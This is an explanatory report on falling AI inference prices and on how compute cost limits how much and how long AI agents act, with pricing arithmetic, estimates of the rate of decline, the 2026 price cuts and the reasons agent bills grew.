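# Falling inference prices and compute cost as a limit on AI agent activity

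## How could the cost of computing hold back an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out through software tools, reading the result and choosing again, with little or no human input between steps. People use agents to write software, search the web, sort their mail and buy things. Every pass through the loop uses expensive hardware, and the cost limits how many agents people run and for how long. This limit is an accidental safeguard that weakens as computing gets cheaper. By common estimates, the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly tenfold each year.

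### What the operator pays for

Language models read and write text in tokens, short chunks that average about four characters. An ordinary web page contains about 2,500 tokens, according to *Pricing*, Anthropic's rate card for its Claude models. AI companies also charge by the token. OpenAI has one rate for the tokens a model reads (input), a lower rate for input the model has recently processed and can reuse (cached input), and a higher rate for the tokens it writes (output). The total price is the sum of the three charges.

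Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Du (2026) points out in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, an economic study of token prices, that a buyer uses up a token during inference and cannot store or resell it. The provider uses processor time, memory bandwidth and energy on each token. An operator therefore has to keep paying for as long as the agent runs. Someone who runs a model on their own machines avoids the provider's fees but still pays for hardware and electricity.

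Agents are expensive because they send the model the same input repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again, because the server keeps no running memory of the exchange. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

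The arithmetic of this is unkind to long tasks. If the prompt starts at S tokens and each step adds a more, then over n steps the model reads

n × S + a × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. Take a prompt of 10,000 tokens that grows by 1,000 a step. After 100 steps the text is only 109,000 tokens long, but the model has read 5.95 million. After 200 steps it has read 21.9 million, nearly four times as much for twice the number of steps.

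Caching removes most of this cost. The provider stores the results of its computation on the unchanged beginning of the prompt and reuses them at the next step. Bolin explains that computation then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. The bill still grows faster than the conversation, because providers charge for cached tokens each time the model rereads them. OpenAI charges a tenth of the input price for cached tokens on GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic charges a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. In the 100-step example, at $10 per million input tokens, caching at a tenth of the price cuts the cost of input from $59.50 to about $7.20, provided each step comes before the cache expires.

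The caching discount is easy to lose because it applies only while the start of the prompt stays exactly the same. Changing the model or tools mid-conversation brings back the full price, and Codex once missed the cache because a bug listed some tools in a varying order. Codex also limits the growth of its input by shortening the conversation history once it passes a set length. Even with caching, input remains the main expense. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared three kinds of coding task and found that agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question, and about 1,200 times as many as a coding chat.

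### Which actions are worth their cost

The cost per action is what the operator pays for the inference needed to take one step that affects something outside the agent, such as sending a message, making a request or buying something. This is a private cost because it falls on the operator, while any cost the action imposes on others is an external cost.

An attentive operator runs an action only if its expected private value exceeds its cost. Suppose an agent can send a sales message that has a one in a thousand chance of bringing in $50, which makes the message worth five cents to the sender. The message is worth sending if the inference to write it costs half a cent, but not if it costs 22 cents. Few people calculate this for each message. They pick a task, a model and a schedule, and then look at the bill, so the rule probably describes how their choices shift over time better than it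 describes any single choice.

A fall in price therefore has very uneven effects. A contract review worth $500 to a law firm was worth running at 22 cents a step and is still worth running at half a cent, so the firm saves some money and may do nothing differently. The number of actions changes most where many possible actions are worth slightly less than they cost. Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars*, a report from February 2026, includes an example of a use that costs far more than it is worth. Users said they were paying $8 every half hour to have an agent read new posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which comes to more than $380 a day. Hardly anyone would keep paying that, but at a fiftieth of the price it would cost less than $8 a day, and some people might.

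### How long a budget lasts

Cost also limits how long an agent runs. If an agent takes r actions a day at a cost of c each, a budget of B lasts

B / (r × c)

days. Agents that run on a timer make the simplest case. OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a personal computer into an agent, has a feature that wakes the model at intervals to see whether anything needs attention. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the documentation for that feature, the usual interval is 30 minutes, day and night, unless the operator restricts the hours.

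Suppose an agent wakes 48 times a day, and each time it reads 20,000 tokens, about eight web pages' worth, and writes 500. Each wake counts as one action. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, an action costs 20 cents for reading and 2.5 cents for writing, so a day costs $10.80 and $100 lasts about nine days. At $0.20 and $1.20 per million, an action costs less than half a cent, a day costs 22 cents, and $100 lasts about 450 days.

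Both pairs of prices are real. OpenAI still listed GPT-6 Astra at the higher pair in late November 2026, and the lower pair comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, the page for a small model sold for "cost-sensitive, high-volume workloads". Newer models are cheaper at both the high and low ends. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each cost $8 and $40. Claude Fable 5.2's predecessor cost $10 and $50, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At the low end, OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic charges the same for Claude Haiku 5.5 on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

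| Model | Input / output, per million tokens | Cost per day | $100 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $10.80 | 9 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $8.64 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.22 | about 450 days |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.11 | about 930 days |

Notebookcheck described an OpenClaw user whose agent woke every half hour and sent 120,000 tokens to one of Anthropic's Opus models, at about 75 cents a time. About 25 wakes in one night cost $18.75, mostly to check whether it was morning yet. The 75 cents matches the price of 120,000 tokens at $6.25 per million, which is Anthropic's rate for storing text in a five-minute cache on models that charge $5 per million input tokens. The cache had probably expired between wakes, so the user paid to fill it again each time.

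Settings can therefore change an agent's running cost a good deal, even when list prices stay the same. OpenClaw lets the operator start each wake with a fresh session, which leaves out the conversation history and sharply reduces the number of tokens. A longer-lived cache can also lower the cost. If the 20,000 tokens in the example never changed, and the operator paid OpenAI's rate for a 12-hour cache on GPT-6 Astra, the daily cost would fall from $10.80 to $3.12 and $100 would last 32 days. Tool fees add to the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge a cent for a web search, which is small compared with a 22-cent wake but more than twice the cost of a wake on GPT-5.6 Luna. With one search per wake, $100 would run the Luna agent for about 143 days, before counting the tokens in the search results.

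The 49-fold price gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna comes with a difference in ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents that model as built for "the hardest end-to-end work", whereas Luna corresponds to the "nano" tier of earlier families. How much the difference matters depends on the task. In Anthropic's published benchmark results, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, against 21.3% for Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, the two scored 89.3% and 87.2%. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that a small model can also make up some of the difference by reasoning at greater length. The extra tokens reduce the saving, however. The cheap model may well be enough to check a to-do list every half hour, but it probably isn't enough for a week of unsupervised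 engineering, for which the operator still pays close to the top price.

### What kind of brake this is

The cost of inference is a brake on AI agents, meaning something that reduces how many actions they take or how long they keep running, whether or not anyone intended that effect. It makes a poor safety measure because it doesn't depend on whether the work is harmful. A step costs the same whether the agent is writing a birthday greeting or a phishing message of equal length. Cost will stop a volunteer from having an agent check a charity's website for broken links if the links matter too little to pay for, but it will not stop a fraud that brings in thousands of dollars.

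The operator's bill also leaves out harm to other people, or external costs. Counting everyone's interests, an action is worth running only if its value exceeds the operator's costs and the external costs combined. The sales message above is worth five cents to the sender. If reading it takes ten seconds and the reader's time is worth $20 an hour, it uses more than five cents' worth of the reader's time. A high inference price happens to block that message, but a price cut can let it through. Actions that become worth running only after a price cut are the ones worth least to their operators, so even a small nuisance to others can outweigh their value. External costs also arise among users of the same service. Congestion is one such cost, according to He and colleagues, and Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that heavy agent use can leave less capacity for everyday users.

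Computing costs also fail to limit an agent when someone other than its operator pays them. Axios noted that on a flat-rate subscription, the provider bears the computing cost of heavy use. Notebookcheck cited a scan that found 923 OpenClaw gateways open to the internet without a password, and warned that attackers could take the account keys stored there and run their own work at the owner's expense. The attackers' work would not need to earn anything to cover its computing costs.

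Cost has different effects on how many actions an agent can take and how long it can keep running, so one can change without the other. When the price falls, an operator with a fixed budget can run the agent for longer on the same schedule, or have it act more often over the same period. At GPT-5.6 Luna's price, the $100 that paid for nine days of half-hourly wakes on GPT-6 Astra would pay for nine days of wakes every 37 seconds. If an agent earns more than it spends, cost doesn't limit how long it can run at any price, because its income refills the budget.

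The break-even rule doesn't limit an agent that its owner has forgotten, because nobody is weighing the value of its actions against their cost. This is true whether a timer triggers the agent's steps or another agent keeps replying to it. A prepaid balance will still stop it when the money runs out, which in the example takes nine days at the higher price and about fifteen months at the lower one. If the account refills automatically from a credit card, the agent keeps running until the owner notices the charge. That charge is $324 a month at the higher price but only $6.62 at the lower one, which is easy to miss on a card statement.

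## How fast has the price of a given level of AI capability fallen?

To track the price of a given level of capability, researchers pick a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models). They find the lowest price at which any available model reaches that score at each date, then fit a trend to those prices. A price list alone doesn't show this trend because the models on it keep changing.

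Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the decline for the research group Epoch AI, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They found that the price of achieving a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. The price fell faster in mathematics, by a factor of 16 to 19 a year, and more slowly in games, by a factor of 7 to 10. They also cite coarser evidence which suggests that prices have been falling at the overall pace since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

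The price of a given level of capability falls fastest when that level is new. At first it falls by 66% a quarter, equivalent to a factor of 75 a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, equivalent to a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competition and better technology eliminate it.

One of their examples uses GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. (They call it o3, but give the release date of the smaller o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, 725 times less.

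A good part of that drop probably came from OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna's price on July 30, 2026. The estimate almost certainly uses the new price, at which $0.0004 buys about 330 tokens of output. At the launch price it would have bought 67, which is very little for a hard physics question. Without the cut, the drop would have been about 145-fold.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some studies track the price per token and others the cost per benchmark question, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. The two can move in opposite directions. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens, each answer costs twice as much.

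An earlier Epoch AI study, from March 2025, measured the price per token and found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. For models that matched GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. Claude 3 Haiku matched its score a year later for $0.50, and Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, beat it in December 2024 for $0.12. The drop from GPT-4's price to Phi 4's works out to a factor of about 27 a year. Epoch's figure of 40 is higher because it comes from a fitted line that starts at $53, above GPT-4's price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's.

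The figure of 900 is based on much less evidence. It matches the fitted line for GPT-4o's score on the same exam, and that line is based on four models released over seven months. The price of reaching that score fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, but a yearly rate assumes that the decline would have continued at the same pace for another five months. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were all recent and might not last.

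The method used to fit the trend line can also change the estimate. For the coding test Aider Polyglot, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* gives three halving times from the same data: 2.43 months when the fit minimises errors in price, 1.41 months when it allows for errors in both price and date, and 1.03 months when it minimises errors in date. At these rates, the price would fall by a factor of roughly 31, 365 or 3,200 per year.

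Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at a much lower estimate of 5 to 10 times a year. The group, based at MIT, multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer at the time. They then fitted

ln(cost of the benchmark run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. At a constant score, cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer watching the budget would not choose it. The cost fell 5.3 times a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 times on a set of competition mathematics problems known as AIME.

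Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's range. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data start in April 2024 and so miss the first years of the market, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Their uncertainty is wide, with 90% intervals of 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA Diamond and 5.3 to 25.9 for AIME. Roodman and Bye's 13 is therefore not far from their estimates, especially since both used cost per question. The MIT data end in November 2025, before the price cuts of 2026, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

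Du found a much slower decline in list prices. Du sorted models into tiers priced above $5 per million input tokens, between $0.50 and $5, and below $0.50. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, but showed no clear trend in the top tier. However, sorting models by price hides much of the fall, because a model that becomes cheap enough drops into the tier below. The tiers also don't account for quality, so a buyer who stays in the top tier gets a far better model each year for about the same price.

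| Study | What it tracks | Price falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cost per question at a fixed score | 13 |
| Du | List price within a price tier | 1.9 (cheap), 1.6 (middle) |

The rate of decline depends at least as much on the level of ability as on the method used to estimate it. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score, costs fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest group and only 1.7 in the lowest. Roodman and Bye similarly found that the decline slows as a given level of ability ages. Many of the actions limited by cost, such as sending a routine sales message or checking a to-do list every half hour, need abilities that models have had for years. Their price is already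 low and is probably falling at the slower end of the range. Agents that need the newest models see the steeper early decline.

Waking the agent every half hour on GPT-6 Astra costs $10.80 a day. After a year, the same ability would cost 83 cents a day if prices fell by a factor of 13 a year, $2.16 if they fell by a factor of 5, and $6.35 if they fell by a factor of 1.7.

### What buyers pay for a token

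Two price indexes track what buyers actually pay. Silicon Data, a market-data company, publishes a daily average price per million tokens, weighted by how much buyers use each model. Ramp, which manages corporate spending, calculates what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), Silicon Data's index peaked at $2.07 in late May 2026 and had fallen 54% by late October. Ramp's was down 48% from a peak of $1.22 in late February. By November 21, Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* stood at $0.65, 69% below its peak.

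The same index was rising in the first half of the year. It had nearly doubled since its launch in December 2025, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI行情乍現令人不安訊號* (2026). The average price therefore fell by less than half over the index's first year. This is consistent with a thirteenfold fall in the price of a given capability, because a buyer who moves to a better model every few months can pay about the same per token all year.

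The average price per token can change even if no company changes its prices, because customers can change which models they use. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that the most advanced models' share of use among Ramp's customers fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said that companies were setting cheaper models as the default for their staff. Average prices also differed by supplier, with businesses paying OpenAI 48 cents per million tokens and Anthropic 90 cents in early September.

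Cached input has a similar effect. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, told Phillips that long agent sessions lower the average price because they reuse so much text. Suppose fresh input costs $5 per million tokens and cached input costs 50 cents. If half of the input comes from the cache, the average is $2.75, and if nine-tenths does, the average is 95 cents. Agents could therefore lower the average token price even if each task costs as much as before. Although the indexes are a fair guide to what a typical token costs, they are a poor measure of how fast a given ability is getting cheaper.

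### The price cuts of 2026

Some of the fall came from companies cutting the prices of existing models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for the mid-range model Terra. Three weeks later, OpenAI cut the price of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol by a fifth for input and a third for output, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). That price was a promotion, guaranteed only until November 21. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 to $3 and $15 in September but dropped the increase, as The Stack reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*.

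On September 22 the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other, which Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, described as part of a price war. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, put together a timeline of the changes:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Input $1 to $0.20, output $6 to $1.20 |
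| August 10 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Stays at $2 input, $10 output |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Input $5 to $4, output $30 to $20 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (replacing Fable 5) | Cached input $1 to $0.25 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 (replacing Opus 5) | Input $5 to $4, output $25 to $20, cached input $0.50 to $0.20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol (replacing GPT-5.6 Sol) | Input $4 to $2, output $20 to $10 |
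| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna (replacing GPT-5.6 Luna) | Input $0.20 to $0.10, output $1.20 to $0.50 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol (replacing GPT-6 Sol) | Cached input $0.20 to $0.10 |

Price cuts for cached input matter a lot for agents. Fable 5.1's headline prices did not change, but its cached input costs a fortieth of the full input price. At that rate, input for the 100-step task costs about $2.80, down from about $7.20 with cached input at a tenth of the full price. Woolf puts the saving for coding agents at 70 to 75%.

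The price of a given level of ability can also fall when a new model matches an older one for less, even if the older model's price doesn't change. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most tasks. Fable 5.1 had come out three weeks earlier at two and a half times the price. For the tasks where Anthropic's statement is true, the price fell 60% in three weeks.

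### What makes the price fall

Prices can fall because hardware improves, because models and software need less computation for the same result, or because sellers accept smaller margins. Gundlach and colleagues separated these with the help of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond the cost of using open-weight models fell 4.6 times a year, against 5.3 times for all models. They took the difference as a sign of shrinking margins. They then divided out the fall in hardware costs, which an earlier Epoch AI estimate put at 30% a year, or a factor of 1.43. What was left, a factor of about 3.2, they attributed to algorithms:

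5.3 ≈ 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.15 (margins)

The same calculation for AIME gives 1.43 for hardware, 3.3 for algorithms and 2.5 for margins. The estimate for algorithms is about the same on both tests, but the estimate for margins more than doubles, so it would be unwise to rely on any single figure for margins.

"Algorithms" here covers every technical improvement outside the hardware, including better training data. Another example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Du notes that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which cuts the computation per token about 18-fold. Du attributes almost all of the price decline to software and design, and none to hardware. The software and design share is whatever remains after accounting for hardware, so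 it probably also includes some effect from lower profit margins.

The price gap between rival models is direct evidence that margins were large enough to cut. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 per million input tokens when DeepSeek released R1, a rival reasoning model, at $0.55. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power more than cost. Du also finds a statistical break in token prices in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's price and DeepSeek released a model at $0.14.

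OpenAI attributed its 80% price cut for Luna to efficiency gains. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the low-level code that runs its models, which helped lower serving costs by 20%, and had run experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. Even if these gains are separate and apply fully to Luna, together they reduce its cost by only about 30%. OpenAI also mentions years of other engineering gains, which may account for some of the rest. But Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to growing pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and Woolf observes from OpenAI's chart that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on price and quality without the cut. OpenAI probably gave up some of its profit margin as well.

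Rivals can exert this pressure without winning many customers. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models, according to Roytburg. Developers who use services like OpenRouter switch models faster because they only need to change a setting. The programmer Willison (2026) moved a demonstration site from a Google model to Luna once the new price made Luna cheaper.

### Are investors paying for the decline?

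AI companies may be using some of the enormous sums they have raised to sell tokens below cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that their curve would probably be much flatter if they added the companies' losses to the price. The investor Tunguz (2026) argued in May, in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, that OpenAI seemed to have subsidised its flagship model for a while before the price rose again.

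Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, adds that token prices fell during 2026 while the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, rose. Phillips reads this as a sign that the industry is selling further and further below cost. The two trends alone don't establish that, because a provider's cost per token also depends on how many tokens a chip produces per hour. If better software triples that output, the cost per token halves even when rent rises by half. A company's losses also include the cost of training its next models, so they don't by themselves show that it sells tokens below cost.

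The size of the subsidy required also limits how much of the fall in price it can explain. If the true cost of a token never changed, investors would have to cover 92% of it after one year, and 99.4% after two, for the price to fall thirteenfold a year. If the subsidy instead grew from nothing to 80% of the cost over three years, the price would have fallen about 2,200-fold and the cost about 440-fold, or 7.6-fold a year. Prices for open-weight models also fell 4.6-fold a year, even though the many companies that host them have less reason to sell at a loss.

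Investor subsidies lower an operator's bill just as efficiency gains do, so they weaken cost as a limit on agent activity for as long as they last. If an 80% subsidy ended suddenly, prices would jump fivefold. If prices then fell by a factor of 13 a year, they would return to the subsidized level in under eight months. At a factor of 5 a year, this would take a year. Open-weight models would limit the jump, because a developer cannot take back parameters that others have already downloaded.

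### Does a benchmark score stand for useful work?

Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy and warn against reading their figures as exact. A reader who signs as Mira argues that the price of finished work also includes retries, checking software and pay for the person who approves the result. Mira expects the cost of a completed and checked task to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, since cheaper tokens don't reduce the wages of the person checking.

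There is little data on realistic work. Of the benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues used, SWE-bench Verified is the closest to an agent's job, because models must fix faults in real software. Costs on it fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but the estimate rests on 13 data points and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so it is consistent with no decline. OpenAI says that Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task, which would be a much faster fall, by a factor of about 17 in a year. But a company chooses which comparisons to publish, and a cheap model can match an expensive one on some tests and fall well behind on others, as Opus 5.5 does against Fable 5.2.

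The objection is weaker for the actions that worry people most. Someone sending a million unwanted messages doesn't pay anyone to check each one and can tolerate many failures. Tokens are therefore nearly the whole cost, and the benchmark trend may be a better guide to that sender's costs than to those of a law firm or a hospital.

### Can the fall continue?

Roodman and Bye leave the question open. The decline has been uneven. Du's index of industry productivity rose about fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% over the following year, before the price war of 2026. In November 2026, the average price, weighted by use, fell 39% from the month before, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Another year of little change could easily follow such a rapid drop.

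The causes of the price decline differ in how long they can last. Sellers cannot keep cutting their margins, and investors will not cover losses forever. Hardware has stopped lowering prices for now because GPU rents are rising, and Phillips expects higher borrowing costs and political resistance to data centres to make AI more expensive to provide. Better algorithms have contributed the most, and there is no obvious limit to their improvement. OpenAI reports that its models increasingly find efficiency gains themselves, which could speed up that improvement.

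If margins stop shrinking and hardware costs stay flat, prices would fall about threefold a year from better algorithms alone, based on the MIT estimate. That is much slower than 13-fold a year, but the agent that costs $10.80 a day on GPT-6 Astra would still cost less than a dollar a day in a little over two years.

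## Why did agent bills rise while prices fell?

Agent bills rose because agents came to use many more tokens, which outweighed the lower price per token. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, estimates that an agent needs 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. It expects total inference costs to rise because use will grow faster than prices fall.

### The parts of a bill

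An operator's bill is the product of five numbers:

price per token × tokens per step × steps per attempt × attempts per success × tasks completed

If the price per token falls tenfold and the other four factors together grow tenfold, the bill stays the same. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two of them can grow. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before they act. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. For the tasks it solved at every setting, raising the effort from low to extra high increased the average cost per task from $0.27 to $1.24. The model took 28.4 steps instead of 14.7, and each step cost about 2.4 times as much, although the price per token was the same.

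Suppose an operator pays for 1,000 such tasks a month at low effort, and the price per token then falls tenfold. The operator switches to extra-high effort, takes on tasks that the agent gets right only half the time, and finds 90 more tasks worth doing.

| Change | Multiplies the bill by | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | $270 |
| Price per token falls tenfold | 0.1 | $27 |
| More tokens per step | 2.38 | $64 |
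| More steps per attempt | 1.93 | $124 |
| Two attempts per success | 2 | $248 |
| 1,090 tasks instead of 1,000 | 1.09 | $270 |

The increases in tokens and steps come from Sun and colleagues' measurements, and the last two rows are assumptions. The operator pays $270 again, but the agent now takes about 62,000 steps a month, up from 14,700. Activity can therefore rise sharply while the bill stays flat, so total spending is a poor measure of how strongly cost still limits agents.

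### Longer reasoning

Providers charge for a model's reasoning text as output, even when the customer never sees it. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a comparison of models across benchmarks, this hidden text made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs with reasoning switched on. The share was lower at low effort settings and on tasks with long final answers.

Sun and colleagues found that raising a model's effort setting works more like applying a fixed multiplier than saving extra reasoning for hard problems, so easy tasks cost more too. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. More effort also didn't always solve more tasks. When they moved GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. They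 ran each task only once per setting, so chance probably explains some of those losses.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found a similar increase with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Over 2,700 runs on five coding tasks, the typical cost rose from $0.117 at low effort to $0.561 at maximum. The model already solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so the extra effort had little to improve.

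Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. On tasks it could solve both ways, GPT-5.6 Luna took 21.5 steps with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the run without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. The cheapest dependable policy that Sun and colleagues tested was to start at the lowest effort and raise it only after a check showed that the answer was wrong. This did at least as well as always using the top setting, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. But it needs a reliable check, which many users don't have. They can see that a task succeeded but not whether a cheaper setting would also have worked.

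### Rereading the same text

Longer runs also cost more because the model rereads the conversation at every step. In the SWE-Bench Pro comparison, input accounted for 43 cents of the 97-cent increase per task.

Most of that input comes from the cache at a discount. The share was 94% to 98% for the models in *MKA* (2026), a test of professional tasks. Estimates differ on how much of the bill still goes to rereading after the discount. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that cached input was the largest expense in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding runs, from setup to final checks. Smékal found that output made up 2.7% of Kimi K3's tokens but 51% of its cost, with 96% of input coming from the cache. The split depends on token prices and on how much a model writes. Cached input has since become much cheaper on Anthropic's Fable models, so reasoning probably takes a larger share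 of their bill than it did of Sonnet 4.5's.

For the same reason, a model that uses fewer tokens isn't always cheaper. GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in the *MKA* test, but cost $6.03 a task against Carbon's $5.63.

### Failed attempts and checking

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an agent needs 1/p attempts on average to complete a task. That means an average of two attempts for a task it gets right half the time, and ten for one it gets right a tenth of the time.

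Failures also tend to cost more than successes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* compared 230 coding tasks that all eight of its models solved with 100 that none of them solved. The models generally used more tokens on the unsolved tasks. GPT-5 used less than half a million more, and Kimi K2 used about two million more. The models seem unable to reliably detect when they can't solve a task, so they keep searching. On any given task, the agent reopened and re-edited the same files most often in the most expensive runs.

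Repeated attempts can still be worth paying for. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% of the target performance at $105 an attempt. Taking the best of eight attempts at each task raised the average to 68.3%, at about $840 a task. A hidden grader picked the best attempts for that score, and an agent that picked using its own tests kept only about half of the gain.

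Checking the work also costs money, whether or not it finds a mistake. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both lower and higher effort, it made 6.6 checks per task at lower effort and 12.3 at higher effort. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested separate AI critics that review an agent's work and send it back for revision. Four critics working side by side reached 65.8% accuracy at $0.62 a task, while four rounds of review reached 66.1% at $0.77. A second round of review raised one model's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% and lowered another's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

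### Teams of agents

Some operators divide a job among several agents, which then have to read one another's work. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) measured token use in ChatDev, a system in which AI agents act as the programmers, reviewers and testers of a software company. Across 30 small projects, writing the first version of the code took 8.6% of the tokens. Code review took 59.4%, because the programmer and the reviewer kept passing the full code back and forth.

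The extra tokens a team uses can lead to better results. In *VeriMoA* (2025), a team of agents that writes code for computer chips used 5.65 times as many tokens as a single direct request and improved accuracy by 19%. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams in a contest on industrial maintenance, but this was mainly because the organisers had given the single agents the type of task that uses the most tokens.

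### Buying better models instead of saving

Buyers have also used falling prices to move to more capable models. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*) that the price of a given level of ability had fallen roughly a thousandfold. Yet Fradkin (2025) reported in a talk on the same research that the average price buyers paid had stayed relatively flat.

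Throughout 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, according to the working paper behind the article (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The models they used improved over the year. On an index that combines eight benchmarks, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January and one scoring 0.44 in December. The average prices leave out caching discounts, so what customers actually paid may have fallen somewhat.

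The way companies price new models encourages customers to upgrade. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so customers could get a better model without deciding to pay more per token. New Sonnet models took their customers mainly from older ones. Turnover is also fast. The ten most used models of December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens, and none of them had existed in February.

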